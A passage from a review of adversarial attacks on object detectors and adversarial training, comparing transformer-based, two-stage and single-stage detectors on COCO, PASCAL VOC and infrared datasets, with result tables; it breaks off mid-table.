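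In *Learning the RoPEs* (2025), a paper on how transformers represent position, Hungarian matching gave the detector the best results of the matching methods tried, but some training runs got stuck at poor accuracy. The paper therefore reports the best of three runs for each model. Adversarial training takes so much compute that researchers may be able to do only one run, which makes a small difference between a DETR-style detector and another design hard to interpret.

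In standard PGD training, the pairing may flip several times during the attack, but only the pairing on the final image affects the weights. Free training instead updates the weights at every replay. With the four replays that Li, Chen and Hu used, query 1 could be trained on the car, then the bicycle, then the car again within four consecutive updates, and this may have happened when they trained DN-DETR.

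### How denoising queries avoid the matching

DN-DETR reduces the problem by giving the decoder extra queries whose targets are known in advance. Its ordinary queries are also boxes, unlike those of the original DETR, so the two kinds can enter the decoder together. To make a denoising query for the 100 by 100 pixel car, DN-DETR:

1. takes the true box and moves its centre by up to 20 pixels in each direction;
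2. draws a new width and a new height between 60 and 140 pixels;
3. replaces the label with another one in 20% of cases;
4. trains the decoder to return the original box and label.

DN-DETR normally uses five noisy copies of every object, or 20 denoising queries for the street photograph. A mask stops the ordinary queries from attending to them, since they contain information about the correct boxes and labels. In a test with one copy per object, AP was 43.4 with the mask and 24.0 without it. DN-DETR uses denoising queries only during training, so they don't slow down detection.

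With a ResNet-50 backbone and 50 epochs, denoising raised AP from 42.2 to 44.1. It also helps Faster R-CNN, where noisy copies of the true boxes are added to the region proposals in the second stage. The gain was only 0.5 points (37.9 to 38.4), compared with 1.2 to 2.6 for several DETR-style detectors. This fits the idea that unstable matching is a bigger problem for DETR than shifting proposals are for Faster R-CNN, though the two designs differ in other ways.

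Denoising should be useful in adversarial training. A denoising query for a car has the same target on the clean and the attacked image, so the decoder always gets some consistent training in finding the car in damaged features. In Faster R-CNN, noisy boxes would still have the car as their target after an attack has moved all the region proposals away and, unlike the exact true boxes, they would be displaced from it.

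One possible disadvantage is that the ordinary training loss includes the denoising queries, so an attack on this loss uses part of its perturbation budget on queries that won't exist at test time. This waste may be small because all the queries use the same image features. DINO also uses a form of denoising and still showed the moving-target problem, which makes sense because its ordinary queries still go through the Hungarian algorithm.

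Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train DN-DETR adversarially with and without its denoising queries and track the matching instability in both cases. The next section compares DN-DETR's robust accuracy after adversarial training with that of other detectors, but that accuracy alone can't show whether denoising contributed to it.

### Attacking the loss at every decoder layer

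DETR's decoder has six layers, and each refines the output of the one before. During training, DETR makes a full set of predictions after every layer and computes a Hungarian loss for each set. Carion and colleagues found that these extra losses help the detector output the right number of objects. DETR matches queries to objects separately at each layer, so a query's target can be a car at the third layer and "no object" at the fourth. An attacker can also target the extra losses.

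Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, built an attack on them. It begins with one small step that raises the classification loss at all layers. Then it runs up to 200 steps of a modified Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small perturbation that causes errors instead of using up a fixed budget. The modification adds the box losses from every decoder layer. They compared this with ten-step PGD on the final classification loss, using DETR with two backbones, each with and without a finer feature grid:

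| AP on COCO, ordinary training | Clean images | PGD | Attack on all decoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| DETR, ResNet-50, finer grid | 43.3 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| DETR, ResNet-101, finer grid | 44.9 | 6.3 | 3.4 |

The attack on the decoder layers is better than PGD only on the two detectors with a finer grid, and not on KITTI's driving scenes, where it did less damage than PGD to all four detectors. Its perturbations are less visible, so it isn't a weak attack, but the intermediate losses don't appear to expose a large new weakness. Nazeri and colleagues didn't run the attack without these losses, so it's unclear how much the losses contribute.

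These scores are not comparable with those from the training studies. Nazeri and colleagues let PGD change each pixel value by up to 10/255, while Li and colleagues used 4/255 on COCO. Despite this larger budget, DETR kept 7.0 AP, and its AP50 must have been at least as high, whereas DN-DETR's AP50 fell to 0.2 under Li and colleagues' classification attack. The detectors differ, but the more likely reason is that Nazeri and colleagues' attack was weaker. They took ten steps, half as many as Li and colleagues, and according to their formula each step was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice the whole budget. Such large steps weaken PGD, as they did in the early tests of RobustDet.

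The paper defines the transfer rate as the target detector's loss in AP divided by the loss in AP of the detector the perturbation was made for. PGD perturbations made for DETR with ResNet-50 had rates of 106% to 109% on the other three DETR models but only 55% on Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50. DETR with ResNet-50 lost 32.5 AP points, and Faster R-CNN lost about 18.

This is surprising because R-AP and DAG perturbations lost most of their effect on Faster R-CNN when the backbone changed. Here, a perturbation transfers fully from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 within DETR, but only half as well to a different detection head on ResNet-50. This may be partly because DETR uses only the last, coarsest feature grid of its backbone, while this Faster R-CNN combines several, so damage concentrated in the coarsest grid would hurt Faster R-CNN less. The two ResNet-50 backbones also have different weights after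 detection training.

On KITTI, the transfer rates to Faster R-CNN were higher, at 78% to 86% for PGD. But the rate is based on AP points lost, and Faster R-CNN started with a higher AP on clean images (55.3, compared with 37.8 for DETR with ResNet-50). At a rate of 78%, Faster R-CNN lost about 26 points and kept more than half of its AP, while DETR kept about an eighth.

### Attacking the attention

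The encoder offers a different target. In each of its layers, cell $t$ of the feature grid computes a score $Z_{ts}$ for every cell $s$, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the cells' features $v_s$:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{e^{Z_{ts}}}{\sum_{s'} e^{Z_{ts'}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\, v_s$$

A perturbation can change the output $o_t$ by changing the features or the attention weights. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, found that the gradient through the weights is usually much smaller than the gradient through the features. When one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, small changes in the attention scores hardly alter the weights. On one image, the gradient through the weights in DETR's six encoder layers was typically 3% to 19% as large as the gradient through the features. An ordinary PGD attack therefore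 optimizes the perturbation almost as if the weights were constant.

Their attack, Attention-Fool, raises the scores $Z$ directly, before the step that flattens the gradient. It places a small patch in a corner of the image, with no limit on how much the pixels under it can change, and makes all the other cells attend to the cell beneath the patch. They tested it on 100 COCO images with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, and left out boxes that the patch mostly covered:

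| AP of DETR on 100 COCO images | No patch | Patch that attacks the output | Patch that attacks output and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 4.2 |

With ResNet-101, attacking the attention alone worked just as well (2.1), even though this version ignores the detector's predictions. A patch in the corner can thus hide objects on the other side of the image. Lovisotto and colleagues trace this partly to the learned matrices that produce the attention scores. The largest singular value of these matrices was about 1.3 in an untrained DETR encoder and between 8 and 50 after training, so they can greatly amplify a change in their input.

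Deformable DETR and DINO replace DETR's global attention with deformable attention, in which each cell attends to only a few points, at positions predicted from its own features. One patched cell can therefore no longer attract attention from all the others. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, 2025) gets around this with two patches, one of which redirects the attention points to the other, and reduces AP on COCO to 0. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) places its patch on the object and also targets the attention between the decoder's queries and the image.

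Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, attack the encoder without a patch, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. They record the clean image's attention scores $Z$ for all cells inside detected boxes, then use PGD to push these scores towards a corrupted version. The simplest corruption, dispersion, sets every score to 0, so each cell attends equally to the whole image and receives the same average. Ten steps of this reduced DETR with ResNet-50 from 42.1 AP to 1.0 AP. Reversing the order of the scores, shuffling them, or moving the peak to the least relevant cell reduced it to between 1.3 and 2.6 AP. Random noise of the same size reduced it only to 39.9 AP.

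Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the attention itself is vulnerable. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the perturbation passes through the backbone before it reaches the encoder, and it may damage the backbone's features so badly that any encoder would fail. One way to check would be to run the detector on the attacked image with the attention weights from the clean image. If this restored the detections, attention would be the cause.

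### Larger detection transformers

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacked twelve detectors with up to a billion weights. Their attack, AFOG, is PGD on the box and class losses with one addition. It multiplies the perturbation by a map that it learns along the way, which concentrates the changes on the most vulnerable parts of the image. (This map belongs to the attack and is separate from the detector's own attention.) It takes ten steps at about 8/255. A second version, AFOG-V, tries to make all objects vanish. Jayasundara and colleagues tested dispersion on eight of the same detectors with the same budget and number of steps:

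| AP on COCO, ordinary training | Clean images | AFOG | AFOG-V (vanishing) | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | not tested |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| DINO, EVA (1 billion weights) | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
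| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | not tested |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | not tested |

*NMS Strikes Back*, by Ouyang-Zhang, Cho and colleagues, introduces DETA, which matches several predictions to each object and removes duplicates with NMS. DETA's apparent robustness reflects a poor choice of attack rather than its departure from one-to-one matching. It holds up fairly well under AFOG, but AFOG-V reduces its score to 3.7. The same goes for AlignDETR.

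Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack only with the general version of AFOG. Dispersion clearly outperforms AFOG-V on the two original DETRs but does worse on all six DINO models that both studies tested, although reversing the scores does better on DINO with Swin-L, at 1.4. Attention therefore looks like an especially good target in the original DETR, where every cell attends to every other. In detectors with deformable attention, attacking the output can do as much damage or more.

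AFOG-V's advantage may be partly due to matching. When an attack aims for an empty list of objects, every query has the target "no object" at every step, so no target can flip. AFOG-V beat AFOG on eleven of the twelve detectors, as one would expect if flips hinder attacks. But the gap is largest for DETA, which doesn't use one-to-one matching, so there must be other reasons as well.

These results don't suggest that transformers are safer or more fragile than older detectors before adversarial training. On PASCAL VOC, AFOG reduced the scores of Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 2.4, SSD from 76.1 to 0.5 and YOLOv3 from 83.4 to 2.3. Earlier attacks at twice the budget left DETR with 12.7 to 28.6 AP, but most were computed on a different detector and then transferred to DETR.

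### Adversarial training designed for DETR

No published method seems to adapt adversarial training to the matching, decoder losses or attention of DETR, Deformable DETR, DINO or RT-DETR (a faster relative for real-time use). Existing work applies general methods. Li and colleagues' training procedure for their backbone study makes no changes for transformers, and neither does PBCAT, which they also applied to DN-DETR to protect it against patches. The IoU rule in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* comes closest to such an adaptation, but it was meant to remove backdoors. Jayasundara and colleagues leave defences to future work.

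The computation required is probably one reason. Ten-step PGD would multiply the computation for DETR's already long training by about eleven, and the training can't be shortened to compensate, because DETR scores only 15.5 AP after 12 epochs, compared with 37.9 for Faster R-CNN. Computation is less of an obstacle for successors that train faster, such as DN-DETR, especially with free adversarial training.

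The attention results suggest a risk for general methods. If PGD on the ordinary loss barely uses the route through the attention weights, adversarial training with that attack may leave this route undefended, and the classification, regression and class-weighted attacks might not reveal it. However, Yahn and colleagues found that during an AFOG attack on DETR, which uses only the output losses, a point on an elephant no longer attended to the rest of the elephant by the eighth step. So attacks on the output do disturb attention, and training against them may protect it to some degree.

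Running Jayasundara and colleagues' attack on an adversarially trained DN-DETR would answer the question without new training. If the detector did much worse than under the three standard attacks, the next step would be to add the attention scores to the loss that the training attack maximises. Keeping the clean image's pairing of predictions with objects during the attack would be another small code change.

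## Which architecture is most robust when training is held equal?

Only one published study of attacks on the whole image seems to have trained detectors from all three families in the same way, with the same adversarially pre-trained backbone. Li and colleagues did this on COCO with Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR. DN-DETR is slightly more robust than the other two when each detector is judged by the attack that damages it most, but the ranking changes with the backbone. A more recent comparison on infrared images adds YOLOv8 and DINO, though every detector in it has a different backbone.

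### Three detection heads on one ResNet-50

Li and colleagues started all three detectors from a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained them on COCO's 118,287 training images, using free adversarial training at a budget of 4/255. The nominal 24 epochs amounted to six passes through the images, with four replays per batch. Image size, batch size, optimiser and learning rates were largely the same for all three. They tested the detectors on 5,000 images with 20-step PGD, also at 4/255.

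| AP50 on COCO after adversarial training, ResNet-50 | Clean images | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS (single-stage) | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR (transformer-based) | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |

Before adversarial training, none of these detectors scored above 6.4 under any of the attacks. The training lowered each one's score on clean images by 13 to 14 points. DN-DETR comes first under the classification attack, FCOS under the regression attack and Faster R-CNN under the class-weighted attack.

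Li and colleagues conclude that the detection head may not be critical to robustness once the backbone is adversarially pre-trained. Mao (2023) similarly found in *COCO-O* that the backbone mattered more than the head under natural changes in images, which involve no attacker. The detection transformer design did not improve robustness and may have reduced it.

The largest gap in the table is 5.3 points of AP50, between Faster R-CNN and FCOS under the class-weighted attack. Most of this gap comes from using AP50 as the metric. The class-weighted attack raises both losses, so part of its perturbation goes into shifting boxes, and AP50 doesn't penalize moderate shifts. Plain AP does, and under this attack Faster R-CNN has an AP of 15.1 and FCOS 14.7. The choice of metric also explains why Faster R-CNN appears more robust to the class-weighted attack than to the classification attack, since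 its AP is nearly the same under both (15.1 and 14.8).

### The ranking changes with the backbone

A defender can't choose the attack, so the lowest of the three scores is a reasonable summary. Li and colleagues also trained all three detectors with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network about the same size as ResNet-50. They used two sets of adversarially pre-trained weights, with which the network classifies 44.4% and 48.8% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard test of classifier robustness.

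| Lowest AP50 under the three attacks | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T, less robust weights | ConvNeXt-T, more robust weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 24.0 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | 27.4 | 27.6 | 30.9 |

Li and colleagues don't rank the detectors this way, but their results across backbones support their conclusion better than the ResNet-50 results alone do. DN-DETR ranks first with ResNet-50, last with one set of ConvNeXt-T weights and second with the other. A clearly more robust detection head should keep its lead when the backbone changes. With the more robust ConvNeXt-T weights, the detectors' lowest plain AP scores are nearly equal, at 19.0 for Faster R-CNN, 18.9 for FCOS and 18.7 for DN-DETR.

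DN-DETR loses its lead because it gains less from the new backbone, even on clean images. With the more robust weights, clean AP50 rises by 2.9 points for DN-DETR, 6.1 for Faster R-CNN and 7.2 for FCOS. The reason is unclear, but it may be that this DN-DETR uses only one feature grid, so it can't benefit from improvements in the others.

There are no repeated runs, so we don't know how much these scores vary by chance. Halving the backbone's learning rate changed Faster R-CNN's score under the classification attack on PASCAL VOC by 1.1 points, while the best and worst detectors in each column above differ by 2.0 to 3.4 points. I wouldn't read much into gaps of that size.

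Adversarial pre-training also affects the comparison. When the ResNet-50 had only ordinary pre-training, DN-DETR scored 43.6 under the regression attack after adversarial training, about ten points more than Faster R-CNN (33.7) and FCOS (33.9). Under the class-weighted attack, Faster R-CNN scored highest at 22.1, followed by DN-DETR (17.5) and FCOS (16.6). With adversarial pre-training, the spread between the detectors shrank to 3.9 points under the regression attack but stayed about the same under the class-weighted attack.

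### Boxes that fit less tightly

With every backbone, Faster R-CNN differs from the other detectors under the regression attack. It still finds most of the objects it finds on clean images, but its boxes fit much less well. The poorer fit shows up at an IoU threshold of 0.75, which a box around a 100 by 100 pixel car fails if it is shifted sideways by more than 14 pixels. The 0.5 threshold allows 33 pixels.

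| Average precision at IoU 0.75, ResNet-50 | Clean images | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 31.6 | 15.1 | 17.0 | 14.0 |
| FCOS | 32.4 | 15.9 | 28.0 | 15.1 |
| DN-DETR | 33.4 | 17.1 | 25.0 | 15.8 |

On clean images, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR score within two points of one another. Under the regression attack, FCOS keeps 86% of its score, DN-DETR 75% and Faster R-CNN 54%. With the more robust ConvNeXt-T weights, the scores under this attack are 20.8 for Faster R-CNN, 32.2 for FCOS and 28.2 for DN-DETR. With an ordinarily pre-trained ResNet-50, they are 12.7, 20.6 and 22.7 respectively. Faster R-CNN is last by at least seven points each time, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The detection head evidently matters for applications that need precise boxes, such as estimating the distance to a car from its size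 in the image.

The two-stage design may explain this. Faster R-CNN adjusts each box twice. The first adjustment produces a proposal, and the second uses features pooled from inside that proposal. If the attack shifts the proposal, the second stage has to correct it using features from slightly the wrong place.

However, the attack may not be equally strong on all three detectors, because they have different regression losses. Faster R-CNN has one in each stage, FCOS has a box loss and a centre-ness loss, and DN-DETR has box losses after every decoder layer. Li and colleagues do not specify, in the paper or in the documentation released with their code, whether the attack on Faster R-CNN raises both losses or only the second-stage loss. Running that attack with and without the proposal network's box loss would show how much of the damage starts in the first stage.

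### Small objects, large objects and types of error

COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels and as large if it covers more than 96 by 96. The detectors differ more by object size than they do overall:

| AP on COCO, ResNet-50 | Small, clean | Small, attacked | Medium, clean | Medium, attacked | Large, clean | Large, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 15.0 | 5.6 | 32.4 | 14.9 | 40.7 | 22.2 |
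| FCOS | 16.4 | 6.4 | 33.2 | 16.0 | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| DN-DETR | 12.5 | 5.3 | 34.1 | 17.7 | 49.6 | 26.7 |

DN-DETR is the best of the three detectors on large objects and the worst on small ones, with and without the classification attack. The order is the same under all three attacks with ResNet-50 and with the more robust ConvNeXt-T weights, and under the classification attack with the less robust ConvNeXt-T weights. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each object size follows clean accuracy at that size. They suggest that DN-DETR does well on large objects because it uses a single feature grid.

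Results by object size are more useful for choosing a detector than the overall ranking. When the objects that matter fill a large part of the image, DN-DETR leads by 1.4 to 5.5 points in every test here.

Adversarial training and the classification attack both reduce FCOS's AP proportionally more on small objects than on large ones. Adversarial training lowers its clean AP on small objects from 26.4 to 16.4, a loss of 38%, compared with 25% on large objects. The classification attack then removes 61% of the remaining AP on small objects and 45% on large ones. Li and colleagues suggest that designs meant to help with small objects, such as multiple feature grids, stop working properly under strong attacks. That fits the results under the classification attack, where FCOS's lead over DN-DETR on small objects shrinks from 3.9 points on clean images to 1.1. But under the regression attack, FCOS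 scores 14.0 on small objects and DN-DETR 8.2, so the finer grids still seem to help there.

To find out what goes wrong, Li and colleagues used COCO's error analysis tool. It plots precision against recall, then redraws the curve several times, each time ignoring one more type of mistake. The area between two successive curves shows how much that type of mistake lowers average precision. On the street photograph, the tool would distinguish between a badly placed box around the car, a car labelled "truck", a "pedestrian" on an empty stretch of pavement, and a bicycle with no box.

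In all three detectors, the classification attack mainly caused missed objects and false detections in the background. Confusion between classes played a smaller part. This makes sense because the classification loss in these detectors also covers background. Li and colleagues propose aiming adversarial training at small objects and adding modules that separate objects from background more reliably. The breakdown of errors covers only the classification attack, and the regression attack would presumably misplace more boxes.

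### How equal the comparison was

The same training settings may not suit all three detectors equally well. Li and colleagues chose theirs in experiments with Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, which may have favoured that detector. DN-DETR may also need longer training. Their version reached 41.4 AP without adversarial training, while the original paper reported 44.1 after 50 epochs.

The detectors differ in more than the feature that defines each family. DN-DETR has no NMS or fixed anchors, but it also uses a single feature grid, while the other two use several. FCOS's head appears to use group normalization, a relative of batch normalization, judging by the name of its configuration file in the code that Li and colleagues released. The SSD experiments in *LipSSD* showed that such details can matter. If one detector does better than another, we can't tell from the table which of these differences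 is responsible.

All three test attacks are versions of PGD, which may be weaker than it should be against Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR. The usual gradient for Faster R-CNN ignores how moving a proposal affects the second stage, and DN-DETR's matching can change between attack steps. FCOS has neither problem. It has the lowest worst-case score with two of the three sets of backbone weights, but part of that deficit may be because PGD works properly on it.

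A different kind of attack could change the ranking again. *DetectSec*, a platform for running 13 attacks on 18 standard detectors, showed that targeted attacks, which push the detector towards a particular wrong answer, damage two-stage detectors more than untargeted attacks do. All the attacks in the COCO comparison are untargeted, so it may overstate Faster R-CNN's robustness. The comparison also includes no version of YOLO and no anchor-based single-stage detector.

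### Four detectors on infrared images

Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, cover some of the missing detectors. They trained SSD, Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and DINO on three sets of infrared images, mostly of road scenes. M³FD has 4,200 images and six classes, FLIR-ADAS has about 9,700 images and 15 classes, and the KAIST subset has about 9,900 images, with pedestrians as essentially the only class. They trained each detector for 100 epochs with several existing methods, including MTD and CWAT. They then attacked the detectors with three versions of PGD (ten steps at 8/255), the class-weighted attack with its original paper's settings, and DAG with 150 steps.

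The following scores are for CWAT, the method that trains on the class-weighted attack. "Attacked" is the lowest score under the five attacks:

| AP50 after CWAT | Backbone | M³FD, clean | M³FD, attacked | FLIR-ADAS, clean | FLIR-ADAS, attacked | KAIST, clean | KAIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | VGG-16 | 51.1 | 34.1 | 40.5 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 30.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 62.6 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 46.0 | 57.7 | 46.9 |
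| YOLOv8 | its own | 67.6 | 59.6 | 53.5 | 41.6 | 58.8 | 52.2 |
| DINO | InternImage | 71.6 | 60.3 | 66.8 | 54.6 | 71.2 | 56.2 |

DINO ranks first and SSD last on all three datasets. YOLOv8 beats Faster R-CNN on M³FD and KAIST but loses to it on FLIR-ADAS. With MTD, DINO is still first and SSD last, while YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN are nearly tied on KAIST (41.6 and 41.7).

Much of DINO's lead comes from its higher accuracy on clean images, where it was also the best of the four on every dataset before any adversarial training. Under attack, Faster R-CNN keeps 81% to 87% of its clean accuracy, YOLOv8 78% to 89% and DINO 79% to 84%, and none of the three is consistently best. SSD keeps only 67% to 69%, but it also has the oldest backbone and the smallest input images, so its larger loss can't easily be attributed to its anchors.

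The detectors use different backbones, so these results can't be attributed to the detection heads alone. InternImage is a family of modern convolutional networks, while VGG-16 dates from 2014. DINO was also trained with Adam, and the other three detectors with SGD. Zhao and colleagues don't describe the backbones' pre-training in their experimental settings, so one detector may have started from much better weights than another.

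These attacks also look weak. At the same budget on PASCAL VOC, Faster R-CNN kept about a third of its clean accuracy after CWAT, and an undefended Faster R-CNN scored 0.1 under the classification attack, compared with 15.6 on M³FD. Infrared road scenes with few classes are probably easier, but RobustDet's results also suggest a weak attack. This SSD defence fell to 0.7 on VOC once the attack took smaller steps, yet it scores 35.8 under the classification attack on M³FD, about the same as CWAT's 36.3. Zhao and colleagues took this attack from the RobustDet paper, where each step was as large as the whole budget, and they don't give their own step size. All robust scores on infrared images may therefore be too high.

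The corruption tests don't depend on attack strength. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on blurred images in all four detectors. With MTD on M³FD, the score fell from 47.6 to 37.6 for SSD, from 50.6 to 34.4 for Faster R-CNN, from 57.3 to 41.0 for YOLOv8 and from 55.7 to 38.4 for DINO. These losses are similar to or somewhat smaller than those on clean images, so adversarial training didn't give any of the architectures extra protection against blur.

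### Using heat to weight the training images

The main purpose of the infrared study was to introduce a new training method, knowledge-guided adversarial training (KGAT). Brightness in an infrared image depends largely on how much heat an object gives off. The absolute values change with the weather and the time of day, but the order of some classes from brightest to darkest is fairly stable. KGAT gives more weight to training images on which the detector's predictions contradict this order:

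1. Average the brightness inside the true boxes of each class and rank the classes.
2. Do the same with the boxes that the detector predicts on the attacked image.
3. Compare the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
4. Multiply the image's detection loss by a weight that increases as $\rho$ falls.

With $K$ classes, and with $r_k$ and $r'_k$ as the true and predicted ranks of class $k$, the correlation and the weight are

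$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k - r'_k)^2}{K(K^2-1)}, \qquad w = 1 - \log(0.5\,\rho + 1)$$

Suppose the true order in an image is person, bus, car, truck, and the attack makes the detector place its "person" boxes on cold road. "Person" drops from first to last and the other three classes each move up by one. The squared rank differences add up to 12, so $\rho$ is −0.2. The weight is about 1.1, compared with about 0.6 if the rankings had agreed, so the image counts almost twice as much in the next update.

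A second weight, $(0.95 + 0.1S)^{1.1}$, favours images whose classes have a stable order across the dataset, where $S$ measures that stability from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues added both weights to several existing methods. One of these was SALC, which combines adversarial training with changes to the detector's architecture:

| Lowest AP50 under five attacks, M³FD | SSD | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | DINO |
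|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.4 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| MTD | 32.4 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| CWAT | 34.1 | 54.3 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| SALC | 34.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 | 59.4 |
| SALC with KGAT | 37.1 | 60.8 | 67.1 | 65.9 |

KGAT improves all four detectors, and with it YOLOv8 overtakes DINO. But the heat rankings may not be the reason. KGAT may partly work by concentrating on difficult images, because an image on which the detector misplaces its boxes will tend to get a high weight whatever the temperatures are. KAIST allows a rough check because it has a single class, which leaves little to rank except pedestrians against the background. Adding KGAT to SALC gained an average of 3.0 to 7.9 points there across clean, attacked and corrupted images, depending on the detector, almost as much as the 3.1 to 8.3 points on M³FD. Zhao and colleagues take the slightly smaller gains on KAIST as support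 for their heat-ranking explanation. A better test would be to weight images by their detection loss alone and see whether the gains disappear.

The second weight can only vary between about 0.95 and 1.06, yet adding it to YOLOv8 with MTD raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points and the score under the regression attack by 3.9. Either a change of about 5% in the weights is surprisingly effective or scores vary by several points from run to run. The study reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell which. If scores do vary that much, DINO's lead of less than one point over YOLOv8 with MTD, CWAT or SALC is too small to show a real difference.

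Zhao and colleagues also trained two detectors designed for infrared images, one of which puts the detection head of Mask R-CNN on InfMAE, a backbone built for infrared. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN, so comparing this detector with Faster R-CNN comes close to changing only the backbone. With SALC, the InfMAE detector's lowest score on M³FD was 61.0, compared with 54.5 for Faster R-CNN on ResNet-101. This puts a two-stage detector ahead of DINO, which scored 59.4.

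## Why does the backbone matter more than the detection head?

In the infrared study, a two-stage detector overtook DINO once it had a backbone built for infrared images. Li and colleagues show the effect of the backbone under better control. They adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR on COCO with four sets of backbone weights. The percentages below are each backbone's accuracy as an ImageNet classifier under AutoAttack:

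| AP50 on COCO under the classification attack | ResNet-50, ordinary pre-training | ResNet-50, adversarial (36.4%) | ConvNeXt-T, adversarial (44.4%) | ConvNeXt-T, adversarial (48.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18.6 | 25.5 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 17.7 | 25.2 | 29.5 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 18.4 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 32.0 |

The three detectors differ by at most 2.5 points within each column, but each gains about 14 points from the leftmost column to the rightmost. The last two columns use the same network and differ only in its pre-training, which accounts for 2 to 3 points of that gain.

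The regression attack is an exception. Under this attack, adversarial pre-training raised Faster R-CNN's score by 6.8 points but raised DN-DETR's, which was already high, by only 0.2. The backbone therefore matters more than the detection head for finding and labelling objects under attack, but it is unclear whether it also matters more for placing boxes.

### The recipe and its gains

Li and colleagues give two reasons for pre-training the backbone on attacked images. An ordinary backbone is itself easy to fool, so the detection head receives damaged features. Adversarial training also needs much more data than ordinary training, and detection datasets are small. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, about eleven times as many as COCO and 77 times as many as PASCAL VOC. Their recipe leaves the detector's architecture unchanged:

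1. Start from a backbone that has already had adversarial training on ImageNet, and attach an ordinary detection head.
2. Train the whole detector on attacked detection images, using free adversarial training.
3. Use the AdamW optimizer, with a learning rate for the backbone that is a tenth of the head's.

The low learning rate is meant to preserve the backbone's robustness while the head learns at normal speed. AdamW is a less obvious choice, since researchers tend to recommend SGD for robust classifiers, but modern detectors such as DETR are usually trained with AdamW.

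The robust ResNet-50 comes from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which focused on accuracy on clean images. Because such weights are public, the first step takes a detector's developer almost no work. Training new ones takes about three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training.

On VOC, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the recipe improved every score:

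| AP50 on PASCAL VOC, plain adversarial training | Clean images | Classification attack | Regression attack | Class-weighted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ordinary pre-training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| SSD, recipe | 58.2 | 25.2 | 44.8 | 24.7 |
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary pre-training | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, recipe | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

Adversarial training had lowered Faster R-CNN's clean accuracy by 21.9 points, and the recipe recovers about half of that. The choice of training attack still makes little difference. With the recipe, Faster R-CNN scores 30.8 under the classification attack when trained with MTD and 32.2 when trained with CWAT. CWAT works best for SSD, with a score of 27.7.

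Li and colleagues attribute the larger gains of Faster R-CNN to its larger input images. The SSD comparison is also harder to interpret, because they don't state which backbone the earlier SSDs used. If it was VGG-16, the usual choice, the recipe changed the backbone's architecture as well as its pre-training.

On COCO, the gains under the classification attack are 6.9 points for Faster R-CNN, 7.5 for FCOS and 9.3 for DN-DETR. Faster R-CNN gained 13.2 points on VOC, nearly twice as much as on COCO. COCO has seven times as many images as VOC, so a larger gain on VOC would be expected if pre-training makes up for a shortage of attacked images. But the perturbation budget was also half as large on COCO.

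### Robust weights are easy to lose

The recipe changes several things at once, so Li and colleagues varied them separately with Faster R-CNN on VOC. All of the detectors below started directly from an ImageNet backbone and had the same number of epochs of adversarial training:

| Pre-training | Optimizer | Backbone learning rate | AP50, clean | AP50, classification attack |
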